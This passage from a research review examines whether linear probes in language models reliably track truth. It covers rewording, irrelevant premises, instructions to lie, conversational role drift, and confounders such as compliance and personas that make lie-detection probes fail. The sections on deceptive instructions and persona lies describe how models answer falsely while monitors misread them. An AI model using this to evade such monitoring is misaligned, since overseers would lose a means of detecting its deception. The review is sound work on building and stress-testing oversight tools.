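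Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model does. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. They measured the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities before and after adding a multiple of a truth direction at layer 15. Domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

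Both effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05, and a change of −0.07 multiplies them by about 0.93. The effects were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal when it favoured the wrong one. The helpful directions worked by making the wrong answer less likely rather than the correct answer more likely.

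Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower directions, with only the narrower ones influencing the output. If so, a probe along the general direction could be good for monitoring and poor for steering. But all the questions were factual, which favours directions found on factual data. The general direction was also fitted partly on sycophancy data, and the sycophancy direction itself did even more harm. A general direction fitted without that data might have done better.

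## Do truth representations survive a change of wording or context?

A truth probe can fail on reworded statements for two reasons. It may rely on a feature that tracks truth only in the original wording, or the model's activations may no longer separate true statements from false ones. Transfer tests can't distinguish between these reasons, because they apply a probe trained on the original wording to the new text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained a new probe on each kind of altered text and concluded that the second reason explains the failures. Their results fit that conclusion, but most also have simpler explanations.

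### Training and testing on altered text

Haller and colleagues altered every statement in a dataset, for example by adding typos, and recorded the model's activations. They then trained a probe on five sixths of the altered statements and tested it on the rest. They did this six times, so that each statement was in the test set once. Since the probe could adapt to the alterations during training, they argue that if it still does badly, the model itself represents the difference between true and false less clearly when a text looks unlike the model's training data.

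They tested ten models: OLMo 7B in a base and an instruction-tuned version, OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion, and Llama 3.1 or 3.2 with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. One dataset was Azaria and Mitchell's collection of simple statements, now called True-False. They made the other three by joining questions to right or wrong answers. MMLU covers exam subjects from anatomy to world religions, OpenBookQA often requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

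Two of the three methods train a classifier, either a linear probe or a neural network with three hidden layers, on the residual stream at the statement's last token. The third, P(True), requires no training. It prompts the model with six worked examples and a question about whether the statement is correct, then divides the probability of "correct" by the combined probability of "correct" and "incorrect".

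Haller and colleagues added typos by making one to five random character edits per statement. They also inserted a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters. Another alteration used the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, as in "Much to learn, you still have." The other alterations were machine translation into French and Spanish, and negation, which reverses the truth label.

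### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

To compare such different alterations, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens u₁, …, u_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Haller and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign that a statement is unlike a model's training data, because a model should assign higher probabilities to text that resembles that data. If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If a typo cuts the last probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.2.

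They checked this assumption on OLMo 7B, whose training text is public. They counted how often each six-token sequence from the statements occurs in that text, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. This logarithm had a correlation of −0.69 with average perplexity across what appear to be 12 versions of the True-False set. Perplexity thus accounts for about half the variation in this logarithm, so it is a usable but rough substitute for the counts.

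AUROC also fell as the sequences became rarer. Haller and colleagues describe this fall as steeper than the one they measured with perplexity, but they compare OLMo's slopes (0.91 for the network and 0.36 for P(True)) with the perplexity slopes of Llama 3.1 8B. OLMo's own perplexity slopes are −1.37 and −0.54, so by the same measure its fall with rarity is shallower. The general finding doesn't depend on this comparison.

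### How far the scores fell

On the plain True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, but did worse as perplexity rose. The network's scores on the other datasets started lower, at 0.75 in the worst case, and also fell.

Haller and colleagues then kept only the MMLU questions that the 8B model answers correctly in the usual multiple-choice format. Scores on these questions started higher but fell about as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 for the network compared with −0.53 for all questions. They should have fallen less if the problem were that the model had never learned the facts. A probe may therefore fail to tell whether a reworded statement is true even when the model answers the question correctly on a standard test.

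Each slope comes from a regression of AUROC on average perplexity across the altered versions of a dataset. A more negative slope means AUROC falls faster as the text becomes more unexpected.

| Model | True-False, linear | True-False, network | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, network | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
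| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

The two Gemma models have slightly positive slopes on MMLU, though with large margins of error, so Haller and colleagues go too far in saying that representations degrade regardless of model or dataset.

The linear probe's results for Gemma 3 4B are suspicious in a different way. Its slope is 0.00 with an error of 0.00 on every dataset. A probe that stayed at chance throughout would produce this result, which seems a more likely explanation than a perfectly robust representation. All the probes trained for five epochs at the same learning rate, whatever the model. If those settings failed completely on Gemma, the probes may also have missed some of the truth information in other models.

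### What a slope measures

These slopes can't be standardized in the usual sense, although Haller and colleagues call them that. In a regression with one predictor, the standardized slope equals the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1, but the table has values as low as −5.30. The slopes would make sense as percentage points of AUROC lost per unit of perplexity, but Haller and colleagues don't describe them that way.

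The network's MMLU slope for Llama 3.1 8B is −1.76 in an analysis of 11 subjects and −0.53 in another that probably used all 57, so the slope depends heavily on the choice of subjects. Three of the 11 are history subjects with very long questions.

Text length affects the slope, which is the loss of AUROC divided by the rise in perplexity. For a given loss of AUROC, the slope is steeper when perplexity rises less, and a single typo raises perplexity less in a longer text. If a typo cuts one token's probability from 0.25 to 0.001, as in the earlier example, the perplexity of a 20-token statement rises by 32%, but that of a 240-token passage rises by only 2.3%. Stray punctuation at fixed intervals affects long and short texts more evenly, so length can't explain all the differences in slope.

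Statement length may account for much of the difference between subjects. The five subjects with the steepest slopes are professional medicine, professional law and the three high-school history subjects, and they also have the longest statements. Their statements average 111 to 247 words or tokens, while no other subject averages more than 63. Haller and colleagues notice that very long statements go with steep slopes, but they still treat the slopes as a sign of how robustly a model has learned each subject.

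A subject's slope can also be shallow because the probe barely worked on the unaltered text. Virology has the shallowest slope, −0.05, but its AUROC on unaltered text was only 0.59, so it had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes for the same reason. Marketing, one of their examples of a robust subject, has a steeper slope than 34 of the other 56 subjects.

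They were surprised that subjects with lower perplexity, which the training data presumably covers better, were not more robust. Professional medicine has the lowest perplexity and the steepest slope. Given the effect of length, this is weak evidence that more training data on a subject would not help.

### The largest model

Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slopes with both trained classifiers, and Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust. But with P(True), the 70B model was more robust than the 3B and 8B models on both datasets in the table. Haller and colleagues mention this difference but give it too little weight.

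A model computes its answers from its activations, so if those answers still separate altered true statements from false ones, the activations must contain that information when the model answers. On True-False, the network's slope for the 70B model is about four times as steep as the slope for the model's own answers. The model could therefore still tell many of these statements apart after reading the question about them, even though the network no longer could at the end of the statement. This suggests that the information was lost at that position rather than from the model's knowledge. The smaller Llama models fit the original interpretation better, because their answers deteriorated at least as much as their probes.

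Two features of the experiment may have made the 70B model look worse. Its activations have 8,192 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for the 8B model, but the probes for both were trained on only about 5,000 True-False statements. Extra dimensions hurt a probe most when the signal is weak. A larger model also tends to predict text better, so the same typos may raise its perplexity by fewer units, which would make the slope steeper.

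The choice of layers is another possible cause. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover the upper half of the 32-layer 8B model but miss more than half of the layers in the 80-layer 70B model, including the middle ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that truth probes are most accurate in middle layers for every model and dataset it examines. The probes for the 70B model reached 0.98 on plain statements, so the layers tested were good enough for those. But Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on plain text and kept it for altered text, which the model may need more layers to interpret.

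### Damaged text and unfamiliar text

Random character edits make a text less familiar, but they also remove information from it. If an edit makes the name of a small town unrecognisable, the model can't recall where the town is, however well it has learned the fact. An edit can also turn "Iran" into "Iraq" or change a digit in an atomic number, which makes the truth label wrong. Adding more typos increases both perplexity and this damage, so we can't tell from the steady fall in AUROC which is responsible. To separate them, Haller and colleagues would need to know how well people can judge the same misspelled statements.

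Some alterations also change the last token. "In Iraq, the city of Baghdad is" no longer ends with the country that makes it true. Orgad and colleagues found the truth signal concentrated in particular tokens, so the signal may have moved to a token the probe doesn't read.

Translation is the clearest exception to the link between perplexity and lost separability. It hardly raised perplexity, but it lowered AUROC more, relative to that rise, than the other changes did. Haller and colleagues take this to mean that representations can break down even on fairly familiar text. However, perplexity is an average over tokens, and models often split French and Spanish words into more pieces than English ones. Given the first piece, a model can often predict the rest, so the average may understate how unfamiliar the sentence is. Translation errors could also have changed some of the facts.

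Negation changed neither perplexity nor the scores of the trained classifiers. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated statements came from the probes and that the representations are robust. But a retrained probe can succeed by reversing its sign. If the activations only encode how closely two names are associated, as Marks and Tegmark suspect of early layers and small models, a probe trained on negated statements would learn that closely associated names indicate a false statement. It would score as well as before, even though the model doesn't represent how "not" changes a statement's truth.

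Such a reversal can be complete or nearly so. In Garg's figures for Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, a classifier that sees only the words, trained on statements with "larger", scores 0.00 on statements with "smaller". The published probe for the 13B model scores 0.07. Retraining either one would hide the failure. P(True), which is not retrained, did get worse on negated statements, as one would expect if the trained classifiers had just learned the opposite rule.

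### Separating the two explanations

An experiment could settle much of this by varying how familiar the wording is while keeping every statement readable. Researchers would write each statement in several common and several rare ways, and ask the model to restate each version in plain words. They would then train probes at every layer and at several tokens, using ample data that mixes affirmative and negated statements so that a probe couldn't succeed by reversing its sign.

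If probes fail on rare wordings that the model restates correctly, Haller and colleagues are right that the truth signal depends on familiar phrasing. If the probes fail only on text the model can't restate, the model has lost the information while processing it. A further check would be to copy the activations for a name from the plain version of a sentence into the altered version. If the truth signal then returned at the end of the sentence, that would mean the model had failed to recognise the name.

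Haller and colleagues agree that unusual but natural rephrasings would be better than stray punctuation, but say they are hard to produce automatically. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write them. Its paraphrases keep the meaning of a question but often make another model answer wrongly, even though the paraphrasing model was trained on only one dataset and one small target model. Larger models made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but for many questions they had first answered correctly, they got at least one of several paraphrases wrong. These results concern answers, not activations, so they show that the brittleness is real but not where it arises.

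*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found directions for honesty in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. The directions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions worded like the training questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 other questions. The score was low whether the paraphrase swapped words, changed the structure, or was made by translating the question into another language and back. The training data for the directions contained no paraphrases, so this is a failure to transfer. New probes trained on the paraphrases might have worked well.

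### Relevant and irrelevant premises

The text before a statement can also change a probe's score, and sometimes it should. For example, "The children are wet" should score higher after a sentence describing children playing in water. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probe scores change in response to relevant premises like this one but not irrelevant ones.

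Schouten and colleagues trained probes on claims without premises and tested them on claims with premises. They used two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo 7B. Their first dataset has descriptions of pictures that the model can't see, and their second has school science questions. One question is about when New York has its shortest day. The model reads the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, then a claim that "June" is or isn't the right answer.

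For Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression trained on isolated claims gave science claims an average probability of being true of 0.50 without premises. The average rose to 0.78 when premises supported the claim and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it, so the direction it found responds to relevant information in the context.

The probe also responded to irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences. Random characters changed the probe's output 1.04 times as much as the real premises had, and unrelated sentences changed it 0.90 times as much. When the researchers trained the probe on claims with premises, these ratios fell to 0.52 and 0.58.

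A ratio near 1 is less serious than it seems, because the ratio compares the sizes of the shifts and ignores their direction. The real premises move supported claims up and contradicted ones down, while random characters may move each claim either way. Claims that the real premise barely moves also give large ratios, although Schouten and colleagues trimmed the extremes. Still, text that has no bearing on a statement's truth can cause shifts of this size, which is a problem for anyone who applies a fixed threshold to single statements.

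Some responses to relevant text were plainly wrong. On the picture descriptions, the same kind of probe gave supported claims a higher average score when the prompt called the premise incorrect (0.71) than when it called the premise correct (0.67). Denying that children are playing in water should not make it more likely that they are wet. The instruction-tuned OLMo was more sensitive than the base model to whether a prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more inclined to represent a text's assertions as true, even when they conflict with the model's own assessment.

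Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions to draw inferences. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations of affirmed premises toward "false" in layers 8 to 14. The probabilities of supported claims fell by at most about ten percentage points, and those of contradicted claims rose. The direction therefore seems to carry some of the information that passes from premise to claim. But they measured the outcome with the same direction they had used to intervene, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

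### Instructions to give the wrong answer

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) kept the statements the same and changed the instruction. They told a model to be honest and assess a statement correctly, to be dishonest and assess it incorrectly, or just to assess it, in each case by answering "True" or "False".

Some models followed the dishonest prompt much less than others. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B answered 97% correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the dishonest one, while Gemma-2-9B fell from 98% to 16%. Under the dishonest prompt, Llama-3.1-70B still answered 60% correctly and Mistral-7B 92%. Long and colleagues studied the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

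Long and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer the instruction called for, using activations from just before the model replied. The probes worked well under all three prompts, and best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the models keep the facts intact and swap the answer in later layers.

Probes trained only on the dishonest prompt can't show whether the model represents both a statement's truth and the answer it is about to give, because under that prompt the required answer is always the opposite of the truth. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and its second is 1 when the model is about to say "True" and −1 when it is about to say "False". Under the honest prompt, true statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). Under the dishonest prompt, they lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe trained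 on the dishonest prompt alone can predict the required answer perfectly from either coordinate, with the sign of the first reversed, so it would do equally well if the model had kept only one of them.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that, in general, training a truth probe on answers that comply with an instruction can't separate the truth from the prescribed answer. It adds that a truth probe can fail even when truth is still linearly recoverable. In the example, a difference-of-means probe from the honest prompt fails under the dishonest one because it mixes truth with the prescribed answer, just as a probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones.

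Long and colleagues write that a single boundary predicts the required answer under all three prompts, but they trained a separate probe for each prompt. To find out whether the truth and the planned answer have separate directions, they would need one set of weights that works under both honest and dishonest prompts.

Their other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. They averaged each unit's value over a whole dataset and compared the averages between prompts. The honest and neutral prompts gave nearly the same averages, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The dishonest prompt gave quite different ones, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. This shows that the instruction changes the activations, as expected when one prompt contains the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", but not that the representation of truth has flipped. In the two-coordinate example, the average over equal numbers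 of true and false statements is (0, 0) under both prompts, even though the planned answers all reverse.

Long and colleagues also identify a few units that are active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other. These units might help detect that someone has told a model to lie. The researchers tested no interventions, so it is unknown whether the units help produce the false answer.

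### Over the course of a conversation

A probe's classification of an answer can change over a conversation even when the model isn't told to lie. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied both possible answers, and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones.

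To track how the probe's scores changed during a conversation, they calculated a margin, which is the score of the factual answer minus that of the non-factual one, summed over all the questions. If a factual answer scores 3 and the non-factual one scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means the probe tends to score the non-factual answers higher.

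Lampinen and colleagues began with a conversation in which the user declares an "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. The probe's margin turned negative within a few turns, and so did that of a similar probe for ethics. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they trained a new one on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, always with the real facts as labels. This kind of joint training, which Long and colleagues' experiment lacks, forces a probe to ignore which answer the model is supposed to give, at least for this one prompt.

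The new probe still failed in two conversations that contained no such instruction. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed these texts to Gemma, which had written neither, and asked it questions at various points. The margin stayed roughly the same on general science questions but became negative on questions related to the conversation.

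The contrast between the two sets of questions is the most informative part of the experiment. The reversal affected questions about the conversation's topic rather than the science questions. If long or strange text had simply made the probe less accurate, the science questions should have been affected too. They sometimes were with contrast-consistent search, which was less reliable in long conversations. The chakra conversation is a better test than the one with questions like "Do you experience qualia?", because nobody knows the factual answer to that question for certain.

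Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations follow the role it is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A change of belief would be unlikely to reverse so readily. Stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that gains consciousness, presumably because they are openly fictional and give the model no part to play. When the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side almost the same, the margin reversed much as it had in the replay.

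*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a compatible result for Qwen2.5-7B. It trains a probe on the model's first answer, then tracks the unchanged probe's score after the user's next message. The score moves with the answer the model keeps. Such a probe could help predict whether a model will stand by its first answer, but it would not reveal that a model had given in to a user while still representing that answer as true.

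The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight in the 4-billion one, so the problem may get worse with model size. Qwen3 14B also showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered the subtler questions too unreliably for the other tests. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects on a model's answers at different points in the same conversation. They looked at only a handful of conversations.

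All of these results come from a probe trained outside the conversation, so they don't show whether the truth is still readable inside it. To find out, researchers would have to train one probe on general and chakra questions together, late in the conversation, with the real facts as labels, and test it on a different conversation. If the probe worked there, the model would still be representing the facts separately from its role. The training data must include general questions because a probe trained only on chakra questions could reverse its sign, like a probe trained only on negated statements.

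## What do truth probes track when they do not track truth?

A confounder is a property that correlates with truth in a probe's training data. If every true training statement is also likely text, a probe that detects likely text fits the labels as well as one that detects truth, and a fitted probe usually detects a mixture of the two. The difference of means then points along u + v, where u is the direction for truth and v is the direction for the confounder, as with the two directions behind the failures on negated statements. If u and v are at right angles, the longer one determines the score when truth and the confounder disagree.

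Researchers can test for a confounder by collecting examples in which it always disagrees with truth. An AUROC below 0.5 on these examples suggests that the confounder outweighs truth in that probe. An AUROC above 0.5 means that truth outweighs the confounder, though the confounder may still affect the probe's scores.

Careful choice of training data can't remove every confounder. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers can easily add negations to a dataset, but find it harder to separate truth from properties such as being widely believed, because they need statements whose truth is settled.

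### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, is especially vulnerable to tracking properties other than truth because it has no labels to favour truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-no property of the questions. It does this by giving the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't establish which property a real probe will find, and a linear probe may be unable to compute most of these properties.

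Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then gave the reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word with 100% accuracy instead.

When the added text was "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes could have done this without detecting an opinion, just by detecting whether Alice's word matched the word in the answer.

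That explanation doesn't work for the next experiment, in which the model sorted texts by topic. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her opinion on the text to be sorted. Almost half the probes gave wrong answers about companies but did well on the other 13 topics. Two simpler label-free methods, based on principal components and clustering, mostly avoided this error, although both had failed in the earlier tests with random words and stated opinions.

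Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all these experiments. The random words and Alice's stated opinions were unrelated to the labels, so a probe could not use them to fit the labels. If a confounder correlates with the labels, a probe trained on those labels can learn the confounder instead of truth.

### Hallucinations and JSON

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a confounder of this kind in tests of hallucination detectors. Many of these tests use *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied material, with hallucinated words marked. The answers come from three tasks, and models hallucinate far more often when turning structured data into prose than in the other two. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors for LLaMA-2-7B. ReDeEP,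 a leading detector, combines measurements of attention and of what the MLPs add.

| Task | Answers with hallucinations | ReDeEP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text | 86% | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summarisation | 46% | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All tasks together | | 0.732 | 0.795 |

A rule that flags only data-to-text answers reaches an AUROC of 0.712 on all tasks together, close to ReDeEP's score. Both detectors do better on the combined data than on any single task. This can happen because many of the pairs that determine the combined AUROC contain answers from different tasks, and a detector can rank most of those pairs correctly by recognising the task. The data-to-text prompts are easy to recognise because they contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe identified them perfectly.

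The logistic regression's scores on single tasks suggest that it also detects some sign of hallucination. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, its AUROC was 0.514. None of the other four methods exceeded 0.552. The researchers recommend comparing every detector with a simple rule based on obvious features of the dataset, which would have exposed this problem.

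*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that spurious associations in a language model's own training data lead it to make confident, consistent errors that hallucination detectors miss. Better training data for the probe might not help, because the model may have no internal sign that it is wrong.

### Fifteen personas that deny the facts

Lie-detection probes can have confounders too, because their training data often include instructions to deceive. To look for these confounders, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 personas that deny well-known facts: five contemporary (such as a flat-earther), five fictional (such as a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*) and five historical (such as a Ptolemaic astronomer). The system prompts describe the persona but don't tell the model what to say about any particular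 fact.

Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered each question once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. A judge model and then a researcher removed every question where any model failed to deny the fact as the persona or answered incorrectly as the assistant. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 on-policy responses.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes, one of them in two versions. On Llama, most probes separated the assistant's true answers from the personas' false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. However, the system prompt alone distinguished the two kinds of answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the model was playing a persona.

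To remove this clue, the researchers placed both answers after the persona's prompt. For example, "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" could precede either the assistant's answer that the Moon landing was real or the persona's answer that the government faked it. The score of a probe designed by Cooney and others then fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it tended to rank the false answers above the true ones.

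The same probe reached 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so this drop doesn't come simply from giving the model an answer it would not have written. It may come from the probe's design, which uses the model's activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" If the model answers in character as a conspiracy theorist who has just called the Moon landing real, it would presumably say yes.

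### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

When a prompt tells a model to play a persona, the true answer is less likely than the false one, contradicts the persona's belief and goes against the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets to test these properties separately.

In the likelihood test, the model first sees 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. Most of these rounds are answered wrongly, so a wrong answer in the next round is almost certain. In the persona-belief test, the prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree. In the compliance test, the prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

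The table shows the AUROC for true over false answers on Llama 3.3 70B. The first column of scores is for answers that follow the prompts that produced them.

| Probe's training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
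| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
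| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes score below chance on the compliance test. The exception, trained on "Are you being deceptive?", ranks the answers almost or entirely backwards on two of the other tests. Even the probes trained on plain true and false statements score below chance on the compliance test, although their training data contain no instructions to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training a model to be honest makes it represent a false statement as a kind of disobedience.

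The result depends on the model as well as the probe's training data. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt scores 0.032 for compliance on Llama but 0.989 on Gemma 3. On Gemma 4, five of the nine earlier probes score above 0.5.

Compliance also doesn't explain which probes fail after the shared persona prompt. Across the nine earlier probes on Llama, scores on these two tests correlate at only about 0.06, though nearly all the compliance scores are so low that they vary little. The probe with the lowest compliance score has the highest score of the nine after the persona prompt.

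### Training the confounders out

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe, a logistic regression, on easy facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The training data contained equal shares of affirmative statements, negated statements and yes-no questions that the model must answer wrongly to obey the system prompt. For instance, the system prompt says to answer "No" to everything, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" deceptive. The model puts more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability on the wrong one, so the true answer is both the less likely one and the one that disobeys the prompt.

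Reversing the confounder in a third of the training examples helps because it changes the difference of means from u + v to u + v/3. The probe then ranks true answers first on a test where the confounder is always reversed, as long as v is less than about 1.7 times as long as u. Logistic regression can reduce the weight on v further, because relying on v would misclassify that third of the examples.

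The new probe reaches 0.976 after the shared persona prompt, and its average over the 15 personas is at least 0.900 in all three models. Most of the improvement on personas came from changing the token where the probe takes its activations. For the earlier probe trained on plain statements, moving from the statement's last token to the marker that ends the model's turn raised the score after the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding a chat format made little difference to that score, and adding the forced wrong answers raised it to about 0.975. The forced wrong answers had their largest effect on the compliance test, where the score rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

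Von Klinski and colleagues note that perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate the confounders from truth. The shared persona test also resembles the training data, since both use a system prompt that favours the false answer, but the subjects are quite different and the probe wasn't trained on personas.

The new probe does not always score highest. After the shared prompt on Gemma 3, it averages 0.900, while the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the prompt averages 0.934. The new probe does worst on fictional personas, scoring only 0.693 when Gemma 3 plays a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that models may have difficulty separating facts about well-documented fictional worlds from facts about the real one.

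Von Klinski and colleagues warn that many other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passes all three tests with scores of at least 0.990 but scores 0.171 after the shared persona prompt, so another confounder must be affecting it. All their personas come from system prompts in single exchanges, so it is unknown how well the new probe would work when a model drifts into a role over a long conversation.

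### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on true and false statements has no correct output for a statement about something that doesn't exist. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that such probes often classify these statements as true or false with high confidence.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how truth probes change when more statements are labelled as true. They used familiar fictional statements, such as one that places SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and synthetic statements with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." For each of 21 models, they trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with one group of fictional or synthetic statements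 labelled as true. They counted the true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejected. For the typical model, these made up less than 2% of true statements about cities, 4% about medicines and 8% about the meanings of words.

These low rates are weak evidence that models represent truth stably. True statements keep their label when the probe is retrained, so the probe only has to classify some extra statements as true. Because it has thousands of dimensions, it can often do this without reversing any of its earlier "true" classifications.

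The models' own answers changed much more. Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or synthetic statements into the prompt and then asked the models whether a true statement was correct. After synthetic statements, the median model rejected about half of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted, compared with 27% after fictional ones. But retraining a probe leaves the activations unchanged, while adding text to the prompt changes them, so this difference doesn't show that the activations are more stable than the answers. A fairer comparison would apply the original probe to activations computed with the extra text in the prompt.

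The effect of familiarity is also less clear for probes than for answers. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with 16 models, reported that unfamiliar statements shifted the probe's boundary most. In the current version, the ranking of statement types by the size of this shift varies between subjects.

### Whose belief should a probe detect?

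A probe could be designed to detect whether a statement is true, whether the assistant would normally say it, or whether the current persona believes it. These usually agree on easy statements, so a probe trained only on those may detect any of the three.

Von Klinski and colleagues choose the assistant's default belief, which they define as what it consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even though the user asked for the role. They choose this definition because a falsehood can do the same harm whatever the model's reason for producing it. That is a good argument for flagging falsehoods, but it applies equally to the assistant's sincere mistakes, which their definition counts as honest.

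Their data also can't distinguish the assistant's belief from the facts, because they discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly. A better test would use misconceptions that the assistant repeats consistently. A probe should score these as true if it tracks the assistant's default belief and as false if it tracks the facts.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet, at least to some degree, to count as a belief:

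- **Accuracy:** it is mostly correct on subjects that the model has had every opportunity to learn.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and stays the same when a statement is reworded.
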